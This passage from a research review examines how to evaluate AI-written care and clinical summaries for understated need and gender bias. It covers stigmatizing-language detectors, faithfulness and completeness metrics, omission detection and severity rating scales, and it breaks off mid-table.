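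The most interesting term for understated need is "uncontrolled", which clinicians added 333 times and removed 96 times. "Uncontrolled diabetes" can sound as if the patient is to blame, but the next reader also learns from it that treatment isn't working. Some of the additions may have restored a seriousness that the draft had lost, though Zhou and colleagues' method would count every addition as new stigmatizing language.

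### What do models do with stigmatizing notes?

Language models increasingly read clinical notes as well as write them. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an expanded version of Goddu's experiment on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with neutral notes about invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm). They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with wording that cast doubt on, blamed or maligned the patient. Each model chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored 0, 50 or 100 according to how much treatment it offered. To compare the effects of wording and identity, they made 128 versions of every note by varying details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race.

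All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatizing notes. Even a single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most.

Wording affected the models' decisions far more than any of the demographic details. Huang and colleagues show this comparison in a chart but don't give the effect sizes in their text. The comparison may also favour wording, because a stigmatizing note can contain 21 altered passages, while a patient's race is usually a single word. Still, the result matters for swap tests. A test that changes only the name or gender can't detect bias that enters through clinicians' wording, because that wording is the same in both versions of the record.

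Huang and colleagues state that only the subjective framing differed between the notes. The laboratory results and vital signs were the same, but some substitutions also removed symptoms. In the neutral sickle cell note, the physical examination is difficult "due to severe pain", while in the stigmatizing version the man is "uncooperative". In the obesity note, movement "limited by discomfort" becomes "poor effort". These changes insult the patient but also make him or her sound less ill, so a model that then offers less treatment may be responding partly to the lower apparent severity. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of tone alone, but more relevant to understated need than its title suggests.

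The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason at greater length reduced the effect without eliminating it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. The main experiment turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so models in ordinary use might be somewhat less affected. None of the models wrote a summary for someone else, so the experiment doesn't show whether a summariser would repeat the hostile wording, remove it, or omit the symptoms along with it.

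### How well can software detect stigmatizing language?

A language model can judge a word in context, which a word search can't, but its accuracy depends heavily on how evaluators set it up. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) extracted passages containing any of 55 listed words. Clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral, and more than half were neutral. The researchers compared detectors by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the relevant passages and raises few false alarms.

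| Detector and set-up | F1 on maternity notes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), instruction only | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3, told which word to judge | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3, also given examples and an optimised instruction | 0.84 |
| GatorTron (345 million parameters), fine-tuned and told which word to judge | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task. It allowed GatorTron to outperform a model about 200 times its size, but the advantage didn't hold up well on notes from other specialties at another hospital, where GatorTron's score fell below 0.70. One reason is that the same word can mean different things in different departments. In the maternity notes, "difficult" might describe a birth, while in the other hospital's notes it might describe the patient.

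Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes under 12 combinations of settings. The models caught between 2% and 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes, and examples in the prompt made the biggest difference. At the lowest temperature (temperature controls how random a model's output is), the larger model caught 15.2% of the stigmatizing notes without examples and 94.1% with six. But with the examples it also wrongly flagged 52.6% of the notes without stigmatizing language.

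False alarms matter even more when a detector is looking for something rare. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to find stigmatizing language about drug and alcohol use. It scored 0.97 on a test set in which about half the notes contained such language, compared with 0.68 for a keyword search. It scored 0.98 on a similarly balanced sample from another hospital, but only 0.76 on that hospital's full set of 288,130 notes, where just 0.72% were labeled stigmatizing. The rarity of these notes explains most of the drop, since a detector that caught all 2,072 of them and wrongly flagged just 2% of the others would raise about 5,700 false alarms.

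A detector's error rate can also differ between groups. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, compared notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients with notes about other patients. Their annotators found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others. When the researchers tested an automatic detector on the same collection, its false alarm rate differed by 15.8 percentage points between the two groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the difference to 6.7 points. An evaluator who compared groups with the unadjusted detector could easily mistake its errors for bias in the summaries. Running the detector on the source texts first, as Rickman did with each sentiment tool, would help here too.

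### A clean summary can still be too mild

Even a perfect detector of stigmatizing language would miss most understated need, because it looks for harmful words and a summary usually understates a need by omitting a strong word. Summary A, Summary B and Gemma's sentence about the woman who is independent despite her limitations contain no words from Sun's list or Himmelstein's, so all three get a perfect score.

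The score can improve as a summary gets worse. Suppose a summary replaces a record's "heart failure and uncontrolled diabetes" with "long-term health conditions". The record contains two terms from Himmelstein's list and the summary contains none. Detectors that use language models may have a similar problem. Xavier and colleagues reviewed their models' mistakes and found that the models often flagged neutral descriptions of fractures, chronic conditions and complications after surgery. A developer who adjusted a summariser until it passed such a detector might teach it to leave out serious illness.

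This problem is worse in care records because a word that sounds like criticism may describe the need itself. Sun and colleagues excluded patients with dementia because the illness may lead clinicians to use negative descriptors more often. An evaluator of summaries for older people can't exclude these patients. If a man with dementia has become aggressive with his wife, both of them may need more help, and a summary that omits the aggression for the sake of politeness understates that need.

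A record that downplays a patient's problem can do harm even if its wording isn't hostile. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*, which examines emergency department assessments, gives the example of a patient who has been restricting food. If earlier practitioners didn't record the full extent of the restriction, a later one may be less likely to consider referring the patient to an eating disorder service.

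Evaluators can still use the methods of this research if they reverse what they look for. They could follow Beach and colleagues, who counted phrases that support credibility and found them in 0.27% of notes about white patients and 0.20% of notes about Black patients. A search for insults would have missed this difference. For care summaries, an evaluator could list the strong terms in each source, such as "cannot", "severe" and the names of diagnoses, and check how many survive in the summaries for each group. An evaluator could also count evidentials, such as "she says". "She says she cannot bathe without help" keeps the word "cannot" but makes the need sound less certain, so an evaluator should check whether the summariser added "she says" or the social worker wrote it.

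## Why do faithfulness metrics pass these summaries?

Faithfulness metrics test whether the record supports the summary. A record that supports a strong statement also supports every weaker version of it, so a summary can become much milder without lowering its score. Completeness, the share of the record's key facts that a reader could recover from the summary, catches many of these cases. It misses those where the summary includes a key fact but states it more mildly.

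### How the checks work

An entailment check uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A program splits the summary into sentences, has the model compare each one with the source, and averages the results. Many of these models can read only a short passage, so for a long record the program must first find the relevant parts. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used a program that finds the source passages closest in meaning to each summary sentence and gives the sentence the score of the passage that supports it best.

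A question-answering check generates questions from the summary. It might generate "What did the person break?" from Summary A, the detailed summary in the invented example. A model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the summary scores higher when the answers agree.

In claim splitting, a model breaks the summary's sentences into short statements that each make one claim, and checks each one against the source. This can find an error in a sentence that is otherwise correct.

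An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and an instruction to say whether the summary is faithful. It might return a verdict, a score or an explanation. Developers also use judges for single steps of the other methods, such as verifying claims.

### Why weaker wording always passes

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) calls a summary faithful only if the source entails it, but the summary need not entail the source. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) uses *F*(*T*) for the facts that a text *T* expresses. A source *T*₁ entails a summary *T*₂ when *F*(*T*₂) ⊆ *F*(*T*₁), meaning that every fact in the summary is also in the source. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" therefore entails "A person is reaching up". The shorter sentence leaves out the shirt but is still accurate.

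Replacing a word with a broader one has the same effect. Anyone who had delirium had a health problem, so a record that supports "delirium" also supports "health problem". Even a perfect entailment checker would pass the change, so better checkers can't solve this problem.

The other methods share the asymmetry because they also start from the summary. If the summary doesn't mention delirium, a question-answering check has no basis for generating a question about it, and claim splitting produces no claim about it. An LLM judge can be told to look for what is missing, although this works less well than one might hope (see below).

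A good faithfulness checker should flag exaggeration but pass understatement. Suppose a man's record says that he "requires assistance with washing" and his summary says that he "is unable to wash". The checker should flag the summary because the record doesn't imply the stronger statement. If a woman's record says that she "is unable to wash" and her summary says that she "requires assistance with washing", the checker should pass it because the record implies the weaker statement. Staff who correct only what the checker flags would tone down his summary but leave her need understated.

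The asymmetry also rewards vagueness, since every specific claim could be wrong. If Summary A had wrongly put the number of falls at three, it would have lost marks for a small error, while Summary B, with its "recent health complications", would still have a perfect score. A developer who chooses between summarisers on faithfulness alone will tend to favour the one that makes fewer specific claims.

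Faithfulness checks can still catch some understatement. If "cannot bathe or dress without help" becomes "The person manages well at home", the summary contains a new claim that the record doesn't support, rather than a weaker version of the original.

### Scoring the two summaries by hand

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, give simple formulas for both properties:

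- faithfulness = supported summary sentences ÷ all summary sentences
- completeness = key facts that the summary conveys ÷ all key facts in the source.

A key fact in their scheme is a short statement of one action, event or idea, with no more than two or three entities. The invented record contains five:

| Key fact | Recoverable from Summary A? | Recoverable from Summary B? |
|---|---|---|
| The person fell twice in the past month | Yes | No |
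| The person broke a wrist | Yes | No |
| The person had treatment for delirium | Yes | No |
| The person cannot bathe without help | Yes | No |
| The person cannot dress without help | Yes | No |
| **Completeness** | **5/5 = 100%** | **0/5 = 0%** |
| **Faithfulness** | **2/2 = 100%** | **1/1 = 100%** |

Claim splitting gives the same result for faithfulness. The record supports every claim in both summaries, at least five in Summary A and about three in Summary B.

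A score of zero is a little harsh for Summary B, which does state that the person needs some support with personal care. If the evaluator had merged the last two key facts into "needs help with personal care", Summary B would have recovered one fact in four and scored 25%. Completeness therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the source into key facts, so scores from different lists aren't comparable.

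### Faithful models that leave a lot out

Min and colleagues used these formulas in MSumBench, a collection of 150 documents, ranging from news stories to government reports, with summaries by eight models. Human annotators judged every summary sentence with help from language models. One model wrote an argument that the sentence was faithful, another wrote an argument that it wasn't, and a third suggested a label based on both arguments.

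The asymmetry is explicit in the instructions to this third model, which count a sentence as consistent with the source "even if it omits specific details" or replaces specific terms with broader ones. These rules are sensible for finding errors, because almost every summary would fail without them. But they also mean that replacing "delirium" with "health complications" does not count as a fault.

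The scores for English summaries show how much the two properties can differ. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 87.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% |
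| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 83.5% | 39.2% |

Gemma 2, a successor to the model that showed a gender gap in Rickman's audit, was slightly more faithful than Gemini 1.5 Pro but conveyed far fewer of the key facts. Someone choosing between the two on faithfulness would have picked the one that left more out. (The other two summarisers in the study were older and did much worse.)

Low completeness isn't necessarily a defect, since the models had no instructions about length or purpose and their summaries averaged about 90 words for nearly 18 key facts. But the scores bear on one weakness of Rickman's audit, which is that its notes were at most 500 words long. The three commercial models conveyed an average of 71.8% of the key facts in booking conversations, which averaged 243 words, and 42.5% of those in government reports, which averaged 3,401 words. Their faithfulness fell much less, from 95.6%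 to 86.8%. Bookings and reports differ in more than length, but the pattern is consistent with long records giving a summariser more opportunities to omit things without saying anything false.

### What completeness misses

Suppose a record says a person is unable to wash, and the evaluator's key fact is "needs help washing". A summary that says the person "is unable to wash" and one that says they "require assistance with washing" both convey this fact, so both get full marks, even though the second sounds milder. Similarly, a key fact such as "needs help with daily life" would hide the difference in wording between the summaries of the man and the woman in Rickman's dementia pair.

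The evaluator could write the key fact as "is unable to wash" instead. This helps if whoever does the matching is strict, but matching has to allow for paraphrase. Min and colleagues' instructions require the summary to contain the full meaning of the key fact, but not its exact wording. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "requires assistance with washing" contains the full meaning of "is unable to wash".

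Severity can also be lost in the key facts, before any summary is scored. GPT-4o wrote MSumBench's key facts, and only about 4% of them copy a source sentence exactly. Most of the rewriting is probably harmless, since long sentences have to be split. But if the model changes "is unable to wash" to "needs help washing", a summary that makes the same change loses no marks. An evaluator comparing groups should therefore keep the source's strong words in the key facts and use one list for both members of a swap pair. If a model wrote a separate list for each member, gender bias in the lists could hide gender bias in the summaries.

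### How far can evaluators trust the scores?

Mujahid and colleagues tested six faithfulness metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways that should not change the facts, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms and restating a claim as a logically equivalent negative. A reliable metric should give the edited summary the same score as the original, but the scores from all six metrics changed to some extent. UniEval consistently mishandled the negative statements. MiniCheck sometimes did too, though its scores were otherwise among the most stable.

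Negatives matter here because care records often use them to express severity. "Cannot dress without help" is logically equivalent to "can dress only with help", and a metric that scores the two differently could produce a gap between groups whose summaries are equally accurate. Gemma used "unable" more often for men, so an evaluator who found lower faithfulness scores for men's summaries would have to rule out that the metric penalizes the word itself.

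One of the seven edits compressed the summary further, and the researchers expected a good metric to ignore that too. By this standard, a metric would be unreliable if its score fell because a summary had lost the word "delirium". This expectation is reasonable for a test of factual consistency, but it also shows that researchers in the field expect these metrics to be insensitive to lost detail.

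The metrics do sometimes penalize vague sentences. On the stories and judgments, most of them scored general sentences that resembled many parts of the source lower than specific ones. On the computer science papers, many scored the general sentences higher. The lower scores are probably because the evidence for a general claim is scattered, so no single passage supports it well. The study had no human labels for these summaries, so some of the low-scoring sentences may also have been wrong. These scores can't replace a test of understatement, because the effect of vagueness on the score depends on how the source is laid out and can reverse from one type of document to another.

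Metrics are usually judged by how well they agree with human labels, but those labels may be too lenient. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators don't apply this rule strictly. They had five language models judge every sentence in four standard collections of summaries, then compared the results with the human label for each whole summary. In two collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

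The researchers also checked some summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one unsupported sentence. A reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. A human label of "faithful" can therefore mean "mostly faithful", and a long care summary that is otherwise accurate could be labelled faithful even if it contains the false sentence "She dresses without help." Evaluators can reduce this risk by collecting a judgement for each sentence.

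Vague sentences also complicate human labeling. Koupaee and colleagues asked linguists to look for summary sentences that were faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. The linguists found 131 among 770, and vagueness was one of the causes. Koupaee and colleagues recommend filtering out such sentences before scoring faithfulness, so that a metric isn't penalized when its score fits a different reading from the label. This makes sense when comparing metrics, but in an audit of care summaries it would remove some of the sentences that most need attention.

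### Clinical metrics that look for omissions

Medical researchers have paid more attention to omissions, partly because they often find them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations (statements without support in the record). It also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* classes the loss of clinically vital information as a factual error equal to fabrication.

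LLM judges detect omissions less reliably than errors, even when told to check for both. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. They measured how often each design gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would result in 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

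Adding completeness to the instructions mostly made the judges flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. The simplest judge flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the complete ones. With the new instruction, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%. Fox and colleagues argue that this happens because an omission leaves no text to point to, so the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check.

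Listing the facts in the consultation first and then checking the note for each one worked better. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, though it also allowed reasoning before the answer, which the eight judges' prompts did not. A pipeline with separate steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and it could identify the missing fact. This approach is essentially key-fact scoring, and it still missed most of the omissions.

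OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, learned which facts matter from 5,000 hospital admissions instead of asking a language model. It did this by predicting which sentences in the notes a clinician's own summary would reflect. For a new admission, it picks the 100 sentences that seem most likely to belong in a summary, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. Each check costs between $0.03 and $0.13. Two clinicians reviewed the detector's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of 250 for a pipeline that used a language model to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed only 71 of OmitEHR's suggestions. Nobody read the full records to count what the detector had missed.

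OmitEHR is designed to detect omissions, but its generous definition of coverage makes it less suitable for finding understated need. It counts a source sentence as covered if the sentence supports something in the summary, even when the summary leaves out its value, timing or method. This rule has the same asymmetry as entailment. Under it, Summary B arguably covers the delirium, because delirium supports the claim of "recent health complications". In the clinicians' own summaries, 84% of the covered sentences were covered only in this indirect sense.

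The other problem is that the detector learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries. If clinicians have tended to leave out women's pain, the detector will learn to treat it as unimportant and will be less likely to flag its omission. Lin and colleagues didn't compare groups of patients, so it's unclear how large this effect would be.

### Reporting completeness by group

The simplest adaptation is to calculate completeness separately for each group in a swap test and report the difference. If both versions in each pair share one list of key facts, a model that conveys 60% of those facts for men and 55% for women has inclusion bias, whatever its faithfulness score.

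Two summaries can have the same overall completeness percentage but omit different facts. For example, the man's summary may include a diagnosis that the woman's omits, while hers includes a detail about her home that his omits. Evaluators should therefore also report the difference in completeness for each type of fact, such as diagnoses, falls and personal care.

The main drawback is the labour involved. MSumBench needed 188,800 key-fact judgements for 2,250 summaries, or about 84 each. A language model can do much of this work, and seems to be better at it than at judging faithfulness. For English summaries, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.74 for completeness and 0.61 for faithfulness. But the evaluator would need to check that the model matches key facts equally well for each group.

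### Weighting key facts by importance

Plain completeness gives a person's inability to dress the same weight as their fondness for gardening. An evaluator can instead weight each key fact by importance, then divide the total weight of the facts the summary conveys by the total weight of all key facts.

Suppose a record has two critical facts weighted 3 each and eight minor facts weighted 1 each, for a total of 14. The man's summary omits two minor facts, and the woman's omits the two critical ones. Both summaries keep eight of the ten facts, so their unweighted completeness is 80%. With the weights, completeness is 12/14 (86%) for his and 8/14 (57%) for hers.

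Several instruments already grade omissions by their consequences:

- *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5 that separates omissions that could directly affect a care decision from those that would merely be useful to know.
- MED-OMIT, a metric that Lin and colleagues describe, weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses.
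- *IatroBench* (2026) scores chatbots' medical answers from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, and multiplies the score by a weight of up to 4 for the urgency of the situation.

None of them transfers directly to care summaries. The 1-to-5 scale gives its lowest score to any summary with more than one serious omission, so a summary with two scores the same as one with ten. MED-OMIT's weights suit a doctor making a diagnosis, but being unable to dress may determine whether someone qualifies for care without changing any diagnosis. For English social care, the outcomes in the eligibility regulations would probably be a better starting point.

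Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can determine the result. A written rubric helps graders agree. When two clinicians graded different sets of findings with Fox and colleagues' rubric, 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones exactly and the rest were one grade away. Importance also depends on the reader. In the 2025 instrument's example, a specialist's recommendation that a family doctor order a bone scan is essential to that doctor, but it is only useful background if the specialist has already ordered the scan. An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any summaries and report plain completeness alongside the weighted version.

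### Testing entailment in reverse

The most direct way to address the asymmetry is to also run the entailment test in reverse, checking whether the summary implies the source. Summary A would do well on this test and Summary B would fail.

Nearly every summary fails a test that covers the whole source, because summaries are meant to leave things out. Adeola trained a small model to treat two texts as similar only if they contain the same facts, and used it to compare 1,600 news summaries with their articles. After the training, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02 for consistency and from 0.41 to 0.12 for relevance. The model also wasn't very good at its main task. It still scored a near-copy with a false detail as more similar than a true paraphrase about 71% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reverse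 testing in general, but a better model would still penalize summaries for leaving things out.

A narrower test would avoid much of it. For each summary sentence, the evaluator finds the passage of the record that it is based on, and tests entailment in both directions between those two texts alone:

| Record | Summary | Record implies summary? | Summary implies record? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
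| "is unable to wash" | "cannot wash" | Yes | Yes | Same strength |
| "is unable to wash" | "requires assistance with washing" | Yes | No | Weaker |
| "requires assistance with washing" | "is unable to wash" | No | Yes | Stronger |

Measures of faithfulness and completeness can both miss the case in the middle row. An evaluator could count how often it occurs in summaries about men and about women. Many of these failures would be harmless, such as "fell twice in the past month" becoming "fell recently". They would matter less when comparing swap pairs, because ordinary compression should affect both members of a pair about equally.

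This test would have the same weaknesses as the models that run it, including their trouble with negatives, and it needs a reliable way to match each sentence to its source. It also can't detect a fact that the summary leaves out, so it would have to be used alongside a completeness metric. It gives the same result whether "is unable to wash" has become "requires assistance with washing" or "has some care needs", so telling a small loss of severity from a large one requires a graded score.

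## How can severity and framing be scored?

A score for severity or framing has to separate how serious a need sounds from other differences between texts, such as length, mood and number of facts. Simple methods that count words or measure how positive a text sounds do this badly. Ratings by people or LLM judges can do it better, but only if the evaluator has checked that they reflect the need and not the gender of the person described.

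### Sentiment and regard classifiers

Sentiment classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled positive or negative, while regard classifiers estimate how favourably a text portrays the person or group in it. Both need little compute to score thousands of summaries and can show that summaries differ in some way between two groups.

Negative sentiment is an unreliable measure of severity, because much of the sentiment in a care note has nothing to do with need. "She is delighted with the carers who wash and dress her" is cheerful, though she needs a lot of help, and the man in "He hated the food at the day centre" may need very little. Sentiment and severity can still coincide, because serious illness is bad news. In Rickman's audit, Gemma's summaries about men were more negative and also mentioned more health problems.

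Some of the most serious facts carry almost no sentiment. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma wrote that the man was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, which allows hospitals in England to detain people. It wrote that the woman's care needs "are managed by her Specialist Clinical Nurse". A social worker would probably think the man's situation was much more serious, although neither sentence contains an emotional word.

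Sentiment scores can also lead developers to the wrong fix. Bias researchers often count negative text about a group as harm to that group. By that standard, Gemma was unfair to men, and a developer could correct this by making the men's summaries as vague as the women's.

The classifiers can have gender biases of their own, which is why Rickman dropped one. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses*, researchers trained a classifier on film reviews and applied it to written feedback from medical training. Its estimated probability that a text was positive was about 5 percentage points lower with female pronouns than with male ones, and about 10 points lower with gender-neutral ones.

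A classifier without this problem can still miss a change in framing. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared language models' answers to people with different stated identities. GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly in sentiment, but they did in hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "possibly". In a care summary, a hedge such as "may need help with washing" could lead to someone not getting a visit.

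### Word counts and lexicons

Word counts are easier to interpret, since they show which words differ. Rickman used them to discover that Gemma often began women's summaries with "The text describes". But a count ignores context. In another of Rickman's pairs, the man "is unable to receive chemotherapy", while for the woman "chemotherapy is not recommended". A program would count one more "unable" for men, although it's hard to say which patient sounds more ill.

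Similar totals for a theme can also hide differences in individual words, as they did with Gemma's subjective language. BART used about as many mental health terms for women as for men, but it used "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men.

An evaluator can test all the words at once by training a classifier to guess the person's group from the text. If the two groups' texts use the same words equally often, the classifier should do no better than chance. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) used this method on language models' answers to library users, training each classifier on four runs of the models, testing it on a fifth, and then checking which words best predicted the group. To use this on care summaries, an evaluator would first have to remove names, titles and pronouns, or the classifier would identify women from words like "Mrs". Even then, an accuracy of 60% would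 show only that the wording differs, not which group's needs sound milder.

Lexicons give each word a score. One widely used list rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how exciting or agitating) and dominance (how much control they suggest). In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) used arousal to measure political framing in news summaries. They added up the arousal ratings of the positive and negative words in each summary and trained models to produce lower totals while keeping the content. For one model, the total fell from 3.26 to 0.84.

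Calmer wording is a reasonable goal for political news, but in a care summary the same score would reward replacing "delirium" with "health complications". The score can also reward bad summaries. Gupta and colleagues got their lowest total, 0.45, from a setting they tested but didn't choose, which reduced the summaries' word overlap with the reference summaries from 44.8 to 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Because the score is a sum, leaving things out will usually lower it.

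Agency lexicons list words that portray someone as assertive, independent or successful. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 used more of these words in recommendation letters for men and described women in terms of their relations with others. A lack of agentic words is a disadvantage in a job application, but in a care summary their presence may be the disadvantage. Gemma, for example, described a woman as "independent" and her male counterpart as having "poor mobility". An evaluator who uses such a lexicon has to decide in advance whether more or fewer agentic words count as harm.

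### Framing labels

A framing label puts a whole text into a category, as with the positive, neutral and negative labels that Alessa and colleagues used. If *f*ₛₒᵤᵣ꜀ₑ and *f*ₛᵤₘₘₐᵣᵧ are the labels of a source and its summary, their score is the share of *n* pairs in which the labels differ:

φ = (number of pairs with *f*ₛₒᵤᵣ꜀ₑ ≠ *f*ₛᵤₘₘₐᵣᵧ) ÷ *n*

On 1,000 product reviews, three of the four models changed the label in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, changed it in 34.5%. On 1,000 news interviews, the rates ranged from 21.9% to 26.2%.

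Some of these changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and they matched the star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews that Alessa and colleagues checked. If a summariser never changed the framing, and the labeller made independent errors on 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, the two labels would still differ in about 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of pairs. That is roughly the rate the study found for the three better models. The true error is probably smaller, because a labeller is likely to make the same mistake on a review and its summary, and because star ratings are an imperfect answer key. Still, a rate of 15% is hard to interpret without a baseline, which an evaluator could get by labelling close paraphrases of the sources, whose labels shouldn't change.

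The score also doesn't measure the direction or size of a change. More than half of Phi-3-mini's changes on reviews were from positive to neutral, which is a different fault from making complaints sound milder. If a summary turns "cannot walk" into "has some trouble walking", both the source and the summary may be classed as negative, so the score would show no change.

One remedy that Alessa and colleagues tested was to make negative words less likely as the model wrote. This reduced framing changes in one model's review summaries from 14.5% to 13.6%, but on news interviews the rate rose from 21.9% to 24.9%. The remedy would be dangerous in social care, because the suppressed words might well be the ones that describe the need.

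### Counting shifts in one direction

An evaluator checking for understated need wants to know how often summaries make a need sound less serious than the source does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides a good template, although it studies a different shift in meaning. It tested whether models make scientific findings sound broader than they are. For example, an abstract might report that a treatment helped the patients in a trial, and the summary might say that the treatment helps patients.

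The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, and two experts coded the summaries and their sources by the same three criteria. A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, moved from the past to the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

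Peters and Chin-Yee counted broadenings and narrowings separately. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had a restricted conclusion that a summary could broaden, and 20 had a broad one that a summary could narrow. Three models, given a plain request for a summary, produced the following results.

| Model | Broadened, out of 80 | Narrowed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
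| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Claude broadened and narrowed conclusions at almost equal rates, even though it broadened them 14 times and narrowed them three times, because it had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one. An evaluator of care summaries should likewise divide the number of softened needs by the number that could have been softened, and do the same for needs that the summary made stronger.

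Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's broadenings from 14 to eight. Evaluators should therefore test a summariser with the exact instructions that staff will use. Human experts' summaries of full medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles, while the models' summaries of the same articles were. A text can therefore be shortened without broadening its conclusions, and summaries by experienced social workers could show whether it can also be shortened without softening them.

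The same approach works for framing. An evaluator could code each sentence about a need for whether it:

- has the document as its subject, as in "The text describes"
- leads with what the person can do
- attributes the need to the person's own account, as in "she says".

Coding the source by the same rules shows whether the summariser introduced the framing or copied it. But these yes-or-no codes, like the reverse entailment test, don't measure how much a summary softens the source.

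### Rating each need from 0 to 4

Distinguishing small shifts from large ones is important because many errors in medical summaries are matters of degree. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, and few were outright fabrications. Expert panels often use graded scales, but not usually for severity. For instance, the specialists in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) scored summaries out of 10 for correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness.

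Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, came closer to a severity score. They had models turn partly artificial menstrual health records into summaries for patients, and an LLM judge rated the tone of each summary from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming). The judge didn't compare the summary with the record, so a score of 0.2 could be right for a healthy person but much too low for someone who is ill. Ayadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no correct value, and they haven't yet checked any of their measures against expert judgement.

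Rating the source as well solves the first problem. The following scale is an illustration, not an established instrument:

| Rating | How the text describes the need |
|---|---|
| 0 | No difficulty |
| 1 | Some difficulty, but the person manages alone |
| 2 | The person sometimes needs help |
| 3 | The person needs help every time |
| 4 | The person cannot do it even with help, or is in immediate danger |

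The evaluator lists the needs in the source record and has raters score how severe each one sounds in the record and in the summary. Different raters should score the two texts, because someone who has just read "cannot wash without help" may read the same meaning into a vaguer sentence. The severity shift is the summary's rating minus the record's, so a negative number means the need sounds milder in the summary.

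Suppose the records of Mr and Mrs Hall, the invented swap pair, both describe a person who "cannot wash without help and gets lost whenever they go out alone".

| Need | Source | Mr Hall's summary | Shift | Mrs Hall's summary | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
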